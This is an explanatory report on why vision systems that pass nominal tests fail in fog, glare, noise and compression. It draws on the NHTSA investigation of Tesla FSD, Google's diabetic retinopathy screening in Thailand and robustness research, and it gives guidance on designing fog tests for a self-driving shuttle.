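In Request 5, NHTSA asks Tesla what it means by "regressions", a performance measure its internal documents often use, how it calculates them and whether the definition has changed. In software engineering, a regression is something that worked in one version and fails in the next. If Tesla uses the word in this sense, a low count shows only that a new version is about as good as the one before it. If both versions missed a stopped car in fog, that failure would not count as a regression. And if both versions are camera-only, comparing them cannot reveal anything lost when Tesla removed the radar.

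In the same request, NHTSA therefore asks for any validation work in reduced visibility from before or after the switch to cameras alone, and any comparisons between versions or configurations. It also asks for everything connected with a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title is poor evidence of what the engineers concluded.

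Request 15 is for the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data that Tesla used to train and test two versions of the monitor. It also covers the monitor's correct detections, false alarms and misses, and the threshold at which it triggers. Request 16 covers which updates reduced false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those updates led the system to miss more real hazards.

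Tesla had a reason to want fewer false alarms. In February 2022, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that slowed suddenly on clear roads. Complaints had risen after Tesla switched to cameras alone, though they also rose after a recall announcement, which may have prompted more drivers to report the problem. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that Tesla released updates, incidents fell to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026, and NHTSA closed the case. A higher confidence threshold would have reduced false braking but caused the system to miss more objects. Nothing published shows that Tesla raised the threshold, but the counts in requests 15 and 16 could show whether it did.

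Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those on regressions, "Radar Saves Us" and false braking, but not for the detection distances.

### Tesla's position

Tesla says FSD needs an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. On this view, a driver who can see the fog should slow down or take over, even if the car gives no warning.

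NHTSA doubts that drivers understand this. In 2024 it wrote that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, which meant deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. Drivers need accurate information about what the system can handle to make that decision. Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can*, reported that NHTSA had already asked Tesla to bring its public messages into line with its manuals. In the July 2026 letter, the agency lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify or correct. In one, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions".

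On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also announced "direct photon-counting", a way of using the camera signal that it said eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA noted the claim in its summary closing the preliminary evaluation (2026), and in the July letter it asked for the tests behind the claim and the software versions that include the method.

Tesla's more detailed defence is mostly secret. The company requested confidential treatment for a submission that includes its internal analysis of how effective FSD is, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that another response has no public version. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were fully redacted or were requests for redaction.

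Tesla executives have publicly claimed that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that the company compared FSD crashes severe enough to trigger airbags with a federal crash rate that includes much milder ones. It also compared its cars with the average US vehicle, which is far older and lacks newer safety features. Even a sound comparison would cover all driving, most of it in good visibility, so it would not give the crash rate in fog.

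### How far the evidence goes

NHTSA has not found a defect. After an unrelated crash on October 13, 2026, Digital Trends (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way, and no report of a recall or closure in this case has followed. Closing the case would not necessarily clear the system. When NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation because incidents were few and mild, it stated that the closure did not rule out a defect.

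Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because the number of miles driven with FSD in fog, glare or dust is not public. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a full response would not provide that number. A fair comparison between FSD and human drivers would also require the crash rate of people driving without FSD in the same conditions, since fog and glare impair human vision too.

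The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA has also narrowed its criteria. In 2024 it asked about crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, and in 2026 it reduced this to 15 seconds.

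Driver supervision makes the crashes harder to interpret. A crash usually means that the software failed and the driver also didn't act in time. But whenever the detector misses a car and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash, so the failure isn't counted. The crashes therefore can't be used to estimate how often FSD misses objects in poor visibility, and they don't show whether radar would have prevented any of them.

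### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

In Thailand in 2018 and 2019, Google's deep learning system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected photographs that people could sometimes still read. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. Nurses in Thailand's screening programme photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take weeks to reply. Google's system could grade a photograph within minutes. In earlier tests, it had caught more than 90% of diseased eyes (its sensitivity) and cleared more than 90% of healthy ones (its specificity).

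Beede and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months of use, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Good retinal photographs need a dark room, and only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. At the others, nurses took photographs in whatever light there was, often with many patients waiting.

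Google had deliberately designed the system to reject images with blur or dark areas, even when it might have graded them correctly, because a patient wrongly told they had no disease could lose their sight. But nurses had to spend time retaking photographs, and patients whose images still failed were referred to a specialist, which could mean a journey and a day's lost work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses were frustrated that the system rejected images they could read themselves.

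Accuracy on accepted images did not reveal this problem. If a system is right on 90% of the images it accepts and accepts 79% of them, it gives a correct answer for only 71% of all the images nurses submit. A test that leaves out ungradable photographs would report the 90%. The rejection rate doesn't show how many of the 393 rejected images the system would have graded wrongly. To find out, the developers would have to make it grade those images and compare its grades with a specialist's.

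Google's team changed the study's procedure so that patients with ungradable images were no longer referred automatically, and specialists reviewed the images with the patients' records instead. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), a later and larger study of the same system, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was almost the same as theirs. About 32% of the patients were referred, either because they had signs of serious disease or poor eyesight or because the system still could not grade their photographs.

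## Why can a model pass its nominal test and still fail?

A test score is an average, and an average can hide very poor results in a rare condition. Suppose a pedestrian classifier is right on 99% of clear images and 40% of foggy ones, and 1% of its test images show fog. Its nominal accuracy is:

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 40% = 98.4%

On a morning when 20% of the images show fog, its accuracy is:

0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 40% = 87.2%

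The model makes eight times as many errors that morning as its test score implies, although it hasn't changed. Inside a fog bank, where every image is foggy, it is wrong more than half the time.

### Why a larger test set is not enough

A large test set that represents a whole year of driving is not enough, because fog still makes up only 1% of the images. A larger set reduces the statistical uncertainty in the 98.4%, but a model that failed on every foggy image would still score 98.0%, and one that did as well in fog as in clear air would score 99.0%.

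Developers who choose by this score can therefore pick the wrong model. Another model that is right on 98.4% of clear images and 95% of foggy ones would score 98.37%, just below the first model's 98.41%, but would make only a twelfth as many errors in fog.

A large set is more useful if the developers report accuracy in fog separately. A set of 100,000 images would include 1,000 foggy ones, enough to measure an accuracy of 40% to within about 3 points. But that margin holds only if the images are independent. If they are frames from five foggy drives, they show only five instances of fog on five roads, and the true uncertainty is much larger. The set also provides no accuracy figure for conditions that never occurred during collection.

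Failures in fog also cluster in time. Suppose a car brakes if its detector finds a pedestrian in at least one of ten successive frames, and the detector misses 60% of pedestrians in fog. If the misses were independent, the car would miss a pedestrian in all ten frames only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same fog at almost the same distance, so a pedestrian who is too faint in one frame is usually too faint in the next. If all ten frames succeeded or failed together, the car would miss the pedestrian 60% of the time. The true figure is in between, because contrast improves as the car approaches. The accuracy per image is 40% in either case, so we can't tell from it how often the car would fail to brake.

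Testing on sequences doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The mean flip rate, described in Wang and colleagues' survey, measures how stable predictions are across frames, so missing a pedestrian in every frame would not count against the model.

This arithmetic explains how poor accuracy in fog can stay hidden, but not why accuracy falls so far on images that people can still recognise.

### Texture and other shortcuts

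Perhaps the simplest explanation, given in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), is that training doesn't require models to be robust. A network learns to use any pattern that predicts the labels, even one that bad weather would hide. The paper cites an experiment with handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel gave away the correct answer. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Models trained on these images did badly once the pixel was removed. Held-out images from the same collection contain the same shortcut, so a nominal test can't reveal that a model depends on it.

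In ordinary photographs, a model can use surface texture as a shortcut for recognizing objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture matched different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. They tested people and four convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then chose one of 16 categories. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture. The researchers built the pictures only from originals that all four networks classified correctly, to make sure that the networks could recognize both objects.

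When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. These percentages leave out the many pictures on which people or networks named neither object. ResNet-50 labelled the cat an Indian elephant, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

A network can do well on the nominal ImageNet test by using texture, without learning much about shape. In the same study, a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects, had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 did so for 92.9%.

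This matters for bad images because noise adds false grain to every surface and blur removes the real grain, while the outline of a car or a person often remains visible. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape 81% of the time. It was more accurate than the ordinary network under almost all the distortions they tried, although it had trained on none of them, but it was less accurate under blur. On ordinary photographs, its accuracy was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. The gain in robustness fits the texture explanation, but repainting also made the training images more varied, which may have helped for other reasons.

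### Training on one kind of noise does not prepare a model for another

Developers can try to reduce errors on noisy images by adding noise to the training images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested how far the benefit extends. They first compared people with three networks trained on ordinary photographs, using twelve kinds of distortion. They collected 82,880 responses from people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. People and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes, such as conversion to greyscale, and people did better on all the other distortions. As the distortions got stronger, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image.

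The researchers then trained new networks from scratch, each on one distortion. Every network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. The distorted images therefore contained enough information, and the network design could use it.

The skill did not carry over to other distortions. The researchers used two kinds of noise that look much alike to people: salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance (about 6%) on the other. Even networks trained on eight distortions at once, which did well on all eight, scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

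The human comparison is limited because people have spent their lives looking through rain, snow and dirty windows, so they had relevant practice before the test. The researchers also had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, so they concluded from informal comparisons that people would do about equally well on both kinds of noise. But the failure to transfer doesn't depend on the human data.

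A model can handle one kind of noise and still fail when the noisy images go through another processing step, such as compression. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 network on images with Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel a random value drawn from a bell curve. When their software added the strongest ImageNet-C noise just before the test, the network classified 57% of images correctly. On the public ImageNet-C files, which contain the same kind of noise but are compressed as JPEGs, it classified 10% correctly. In one example, the network correctly identified a noisy picture of a space shuttle with 99% confidence but labelled the compressed copy a submarine, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart. Many cameras compress their images, so a noise test on uncompressed images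 may be a poor guide to how a system will perform on compressed ones.

### Which frequencies does the model use?

Yin and colleagues tried to predict which corruptions a given kind of training would help with. Any image can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Broad waves, or low frequencies, form gradual changes in brightness, and narrow waves, or high frequencies, form fine detail. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so relative to the original image, it changes the high ones far more. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low ones.

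Their first experiment showed that networks can use detail that people hardly see. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet images with everything except the high frequencies removed. The networks classified more than half of the images correctly, although the researchers had to amplify the remaining detail to make it visible in print. Networks still scored above 30% when the images kept only their lowest frequencies and looked like blobs of colour. Both kinds of information help on a clean test, and a corruption can destroy either.

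The researchers then added one wave at a time to the test images, always at the same strength, and recorded the errors. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest.

The same trade-off appears with real corruptions. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the corruption test that uses small images in ten classes. The corruption figures are averages over five severity levels.

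| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 |

Training with noise raised the average by almost 6 points but nearly tripled the errors in fog. A team that tracked only the average would see an improvement and could ship a car that was more dangerous in fog. Ford and colleagues found the same effect in ImageNet networks, where training with noise lowered accuracy in the most severe fog from 51.0% to 39.6%.

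Frequency doesn't fully explain why networks fail in fog, because training with low-frequency noise can make them less accurate there. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with the same strength as the fog corruption at every frequency. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest. Fog must therefore differ from this noise in some way that affects the network, other than the strength of each frequency. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph.

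The harmful frequencies also differ between models. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and found that the frequencies it is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the network design.

### Evidence against a single cause

Texture and frequency are appealing explanations because both suggest a remedy, making the network use the same cues as people. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested whether networks that are more like people in these respects cope better with unfamiliar images. They took 48 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. For each, they measured its preference for shape over texture, its reliance on low and high frequencies, and its critical band,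 the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. This band is wider in networks than in people. They compared these measurements with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and artistic images and under deliberate attack.

None of the measurements predicted accuracy across all four kinds of test. Networks with a stronger preference for shape did worse on ordinary ImageNet images, with no major exceptions. Some correlations held among networks trained to resist attacks but vanished or reversed among the rest. Reliance on high frequencies unexpectedly correlated with generalisation, although other researchers had hoped to improve robustness by reducing that reliance.

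Gavrikov and Keuper blame the earlier, more optimistic findings partly on how the studies were done. Some studies compared networks of different designs, so the designs may have caused the differences they found. Others looked at only one kind of training or one benchmark, or copied published scores from tests that prepared the images differently.

Their evidence is also correlational, and their main analysis covers a single design trained only on ImageNet. It undermines the claim that a stronger preference for shape makes a network robust in general, but it doesn't refute the result with the cat with elephant skin, which shows directly what standard networks respond to. Gavrikov and Keuper cite another counterexample, a training method that made networks prefer shape without making them more robust to common corruptions. Testers therefore can't replace a test in fog with a measurement of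 shape preference or frequency sensitivity.

More recently, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a network's internal features without assuming which cue is at fault. In *Suppress and Diversify*, they measured how much each feature of ResNet-18, a small network, changes when the image changes. Under both noise and fog, stable features were common in the early layers and scarcer in deeper ones. They then switched off half of the features in the first stage and retrained only the final step on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the stable half than when they kept the unstable half. This locates the problem within the network more precisely, but it doesn't explain why training produces unstable features.

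### Equal test scores, different models

The explanations so far concern the typical network that a given design and training set produce. Individual networks with the same design and data can also differ in ways that a nominal test doesn't show. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Some of these models may cope with fog or noise much better than others, but developers can't tell which ones from the score.

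To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets random choices such as the network's starting values. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. These copies differed only in the last stage of training, where the researchers varied the seed and how they set the starting values. The table shows mean percent accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

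| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The scores of the 50 ResNet-50 networks varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on clean ones. The larger network's scores varied less on pixelated images but more at low contrast, so pretraining on far more data did not remove the problem.

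Choosing the network with the best accuracy on clean images would not have helped. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between that accuracy and accuracy under any of these corruptions, or between accuracy under one corruption and another. A good result under blur is therefore poor evidence of a good result at low contrast. With only 50 networks, they could have missed a weak correlation, but a weak one would be of little use for choosing a network.

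Underspecification explains why the networks differ from one another, but not why they all lose accuracy. All 50 ResNet-50 networks did badly on pixelated images, losing an average of 56 points. Picking the best-performing seed would have recovered only a small part of that loss.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which using a shortcut improves the test score. They cite a skin cancer diagnosis network that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked suspicious lesions before photographing them. The ink carried information from the doctor's examination that the photograph might otherwise lack, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower. Any network trained to maximise that score would tend to use the ink unless developers changed the data or the training goal. With an underspecified process, a more robust network may exist at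 the same nominal accuracy, but developers need additional tests to find it.

The same study found underspecification in a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, the task of Google's system in Thailand. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the new one. Scores vary more by chance on a small test set, and the new camera's set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. The researchers allowed for this and still found a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007).

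A stress test result therefore applies only to the network tested. If the developers retrain with the same program and data, the new network may match the old one's nominal score and still behave differently in bad conditions.

### How close the nearest error lies

A correct answer on a clean image also doesn't show how much the image can change before the model gets it wrong. Ford and colleagues use a short geometric argument to relate this margin to the error rate in noise.

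They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so its space has 150,528 dimensions. The decision boundary separates the points the model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. Suppose the boundary is flat near a clean image, which lies on the correct side at a distance d.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Noise that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect on the answer. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The model makes an error when this part is greater than d. If m is the error rate and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, then:

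m = Φ(−d/s), and therefore d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

If the error rate is 1% under noise with s = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the boundary is about 0.23 away. This is because the inverse normal of 0.01 is −2.33, and 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23.

The noise is far longer than that. Each pixel value adds s² on average to its squared length, so with n values the typical length is s√n. For 150,528 values, that is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image. Noise of this length crosses the boundary only once in a hundred tries because almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary. A change of length 0.23 aimed straight at the boundary would reach it. Spread evenly over the image, that change would alter each value by about 0.0006, or 0.15 of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

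For this reason, Ford and colleagues argue that it should not be surprising when attackers find tiny changes that fool a model. Given models' error rates in ordinary noise, errors should exist at about that distance. The formula also depends on the distance from the image to the model's boundary, which a nominal test does not measure. Suppose two models classify the same clean image correctly, one with its boundary at a distance of 0.05 and the other at 0.5. Both pass the test, but in noise with s = 0.1, the first is wrong 31% of the time and the second about three times in ten million.

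Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the amount of noise that produced a 1% error rate, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction, but the prediction is only approximate for a single image. For a picture of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest image misclassified as a miniature poodle was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong answer found one at only 0.024. Because these searches can miss closer errors, none of these distances is a safe margin.

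The flat-boundary assumption fails for some networks. In a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, errors lay further away than its error rate in noise predicts. A similar network for handwritten digits departed from the formula even more. Its training had made it robust to small changes, but it scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images, and some showed boundaries far more complicated than a straight line.

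The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a share m of an image's noisy copies wrong, and m is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary gives the largest possible distance. The theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, so the clean image may be further from an error.

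Neither result covers fog, which changes neighbouring pixels together and lowers the contrast of the whole scene. Training can move a network's boundary further away, in the formula's sense, and still make the network less accurate in fog. Training the CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks moved its nearest errors further from its test images but lowered its accuracy in the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%.

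## Which image conditions should be tested, and how are the test images made?

Engineers can't test a detector in every condition it might operate in, so they start from the harm they want to prevent and work out which conditions could cause it. For the riverside shuttle, the harm is hitting a pedestrian whom the detector missed in fog. The engineers then decide how dense the test fog should be, which other conditions to combine it with, and whether to photograph real fog or add artificial fog to pictures taken in clear weather. Artificial fog is far cheaper, but a detector can pass a test on it and still fail in real fog.

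### From the hazard to a list of conditions

To be testable, a hazard must specify who is in danger and how soon. "The detector fails in fog" leaves out both. A testable version is "The shuttle does not brake for a pedestrian in its lane, because the detector misses them in fog until it is too late to stop." From this, testers can work out the distance at which the detector must find the pedestrian, which is 40 metres in the shuttle's requirement. The ODD sets the densest fog in which the detector must work, here a visibility of 100 metres.

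The ODD describes the road and the weather, but the image also depends on the camera. A simple way to find the other factors is to follow the light from the scene to the detector, using the four sources of degradation that Becker and colleagues distinguish. For the shuttle, the list might begin like this:

- Scene: the pedestrian's distance, clothing and posture, and whether a parked car hides part of them.
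- Weather and light: fog density, time of day, low sun, street lamps.
- Lens and sensor: condensation, dirt, poor focus, noise, long exposure.
- Processing and transfer: resizing, JPEG compression, lost frames.

*CV-HAZOP* offers a more systematic way to build the list. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to find out what can go wrong in a plant, into a checklist for computer vision. In a HAZOP, engineers take each quantity in the process, such as the flow through a pipe, and ask what would happen if there were none of it, too much of it or something else in its place. For fog, such questions might suggest test images in which a fog bank covers only half the frame, or in which steam from a drain looks like fog. To check that the listed hazards are difficult, the paper compares six algorithms that estimate distance from a pair of cameras. The algorithms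 did clearly worse where the hazards occurred than on average.

Existing test sets may contain few of these hazards. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, analysed datasets for two-camera vision and found that they mostly show standard situations. He used the checklist to build WildDash, a set of road scenes chosen for their hazards. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, describes how to choose images using the checklist. Annotators grade each hazard in each image as absent, low or high, and the set must contain more than 15 frames for every hazard and grade. This is enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not to measure accuracy precisely.

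Murschitz also includes images on which the algorithm should fail, such as those from a blocked sensor. A good algorithm marks the pixels as invalid, while a bad one tends to report objects that aren't there. In the shuttle's case, the detector should report a fault when condensation covers the whole lens, because the shuttle will keep driving if the detector reports an empty road.

A checklist can still miss a detail within a listed condition. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* opens with an invented story in which self-driving cars cause chaos in a snowstorm. Their developers had trained them on images of snow, but hardly any showed snowflakes as large as the ones that fell that day.

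### How dense should the fog be?

The usual formula for daytime fog gives the brightness of each pixel:

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−b d)

J is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, and I is the brightness it records in fog. A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance to the object in metres, and b is a measure of the fog's density. A fraction t of the object's light reaches the camera, and the rest of the pixel's brightness comes from daylight that the fog scatters towards the lens.

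To see what this does to contrast, take a pedestrian's dark coat and a wall just behind it, both at about the same distance. The fog adds the same A(1 − t) to both, so this term cancels when we subtract one from the other:

I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂) t

So t is also the share of the contrast that remains. FogDrive defines visibility as the distance V at which 5% of the contrast remains, so exp(−bV) = 0.05 and b ≈ 3/V. For a visibility of 150 metres, b is about 0.02. An object 50 metres away then retains 37% of its contrast (t = exp(−1)), and one 100 metres away retains 14% (t = exp(−2)).

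Suppose the coat has a brightness of 50, the wall 130 and the fog 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In clear air, the coat and wall differ by 80 steps. In this fog, they differ by about 29 steps at 50 metres and 11 at 100 metres, and both are much closer to the fog's brightness.

The table shows what the shuttle's detector would have to work with at different densities.

| Visibility | b | Contrast left at 10 m | Contrast left at 40 m |
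|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 0.0075 | 93% | 74% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 86% | 55% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 82% | 45% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 74% | 30% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 55% | 9% |

Halving the visibility each time gives fairly even steps in contrast. From 400 to 200, 100 and 50 metres, contrast at 40 metres falls by 19, 25 and 21 percentage points. Steps of 50 metres would waste tests on light fog, since going from 400 to 350 metres lowers contrast by only 3 points. The test should still include some light fog, because the lightest fog caused the steepest drop in performance in one of the drone studies. Fog with a visibility of 50 metres is outside the shuttle's ODD, but it is worth testing because it shows how much margin the detector has at 100 metres and whether the shuttle detects that it should no longer be driving.

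Many corruptions have no natural unit like metres of visibility. For these, Becker and colleagues compare each degraded image with its original using three standard measures: pixel error (PSNR), structural similarity (SSIM) and a neural network's estimate of how different the two look (LPIPS). They found that severity levels are often unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured strength doesn't rise steadily from one level to the next. They do not claim that these measures predict how hard an image is for a detector. For example, a smear that covers only a distant pedestrian would barely change any of the three scores.

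### Combining conditions

Eight factors with four levels each give 65,536 combinations (4⁸). Software testers often handle this problem with pairwise testing, choosing a small set of combinations in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. A few dozen combinations are enough here. These would include dense fog with a dirty lens, but might miss a failure that occurs only with fog, low sun and condensation together. If the route's weather records show that all three are common on autumn mornings, the engineers should add that combination by hand.

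Factors should also be tested in combination, because one can make another much worse. Suppose the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 5 brightness steps. In clear air, the coat and the wall differ by 80 steps, which is 16 times the noise. At 100 metres in fog, they differ by only 11 steps, about twice the noise, so noise that was harmless in clear air could now hide the pedestrian.

A fog filter applied to a stored photograph misses this effect because it multiplies everything in the picture by t, including the noise that the camera has already recorded. At 100 metres, the filter reduces the contrast to 11 steps but also reduces the noise from 5 steps to 0.7, so the contrast is still 16 times the noise. In real fog, the camera adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the filtered picture has less noise than a real one where the pedestrian is faintest.

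Testers can largely correct this by adding effects in the order they would affect a real camera's image: fog, then noise, then compression with the settings the vehicle will use. Ford and colleagues' noise tests showed that leaving out compression can change the result completely.

### Why a flat haze filter tests something else

The simplest haze filter ignores distance and blends every pixel with the same amount of grey. If it leaves 37% of the contrast everywhere, it is right only for objects 50 metres away in our fog. A pedestrian at 10 metres should keep 82%, so the filter makes them much too faint. One at 100 metres should keep 14%, so the filter leaves them with almost three times as much contrast as they should have. A detector could therefore fail the test by missing nearby people it would find in real fog, or pass it even though it can't find distant people in real fog.

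A flat haze filter is also easy to undo. It applies the same multiplication and addition to every pixel, so software can restore the original picture, apart from rounding errors, by stretching the contrast. No single stretch can undo depth-dependent fog, because a pedestrian at 100 metres needs contrast multiplied by 7.4 and one at 10 metres by only 1.2. If the detector's software stretches contrast automatically, a good result with flat haze may be due to that step alone. Flat haze imitates a lightly misted lens cover better than it imitates fog.

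To make the haze depend on distance, the tester needs a depth map, which gives the distance to the object at every pixel. The map can come from a pair of cameras, a laser scanner or a simulator. The *Haze Simulation Module* in NRTK, a software toolkit for robustness tests, uses a depth map and an estimate of the sky's colour. The module's documentation recommends it for early screening and states that it does not attempt to model atmospheric physics fully.

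The fog formula also leaves out drifting banks, halos around street lamps and glare from the shuttle's own headlamps, because it assumes that fog has the same density and brightness everywhere. It therefore represents fog at night poorly.

In 2018, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the effects of simple and distance-aware image changes on several leading person detection systems of the time, including a neural network called MS-CNN. The simple changes were standard ones that use only the image itself. The team also introduced two changes that used pictures from a pair of cameras to account for distance: haze that thickens further away, and blur from a lens focused at the wrong distance.

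The 2018 paper measured the false-alarm rate needed to keep detecting a given person by lowering the threshold to that person's score and counting the false detections per image. Suppose a person in a clear picture scores high enough that this threshold gives only one false alarm in 10,000 images. For a camera that takes ten images a second, that is one every 17 minutes. The paper's worst examples, all from MS-CNN, showed thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold increases, which would raise this rate to between one and a hundred false alarms every second. No vehicle could brake for all of them, so the operator would have to leave the threshold where it was and miss the person.

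The 2018 study also found that, in some cases, testers could predict robustness to the distance-aware changes without depth data, which would help a team whose images have no depth maps. But the team can't assume this holds for its own detector, so it would still need some images with known distances to check.

### Where the test images come from

The table compares five sources of test images for the shuttle.

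| Source | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on real photographs | Very low | Exact fog density, and the same scene with and without fog | Real street, simplified fog |
| Generative model | Low per image, but people must check the results | Weak, since the model may move or remove the pedestrian | Can look convincing without being physically correct |
| Simulator | High to build, low per run | Exact, even in scenes too dangerous to stage | Artificial street, camera and fog |
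| Test track | High per image | Known distances, but real fog or dust is hard to regulate | Real light and camera, few scenes |
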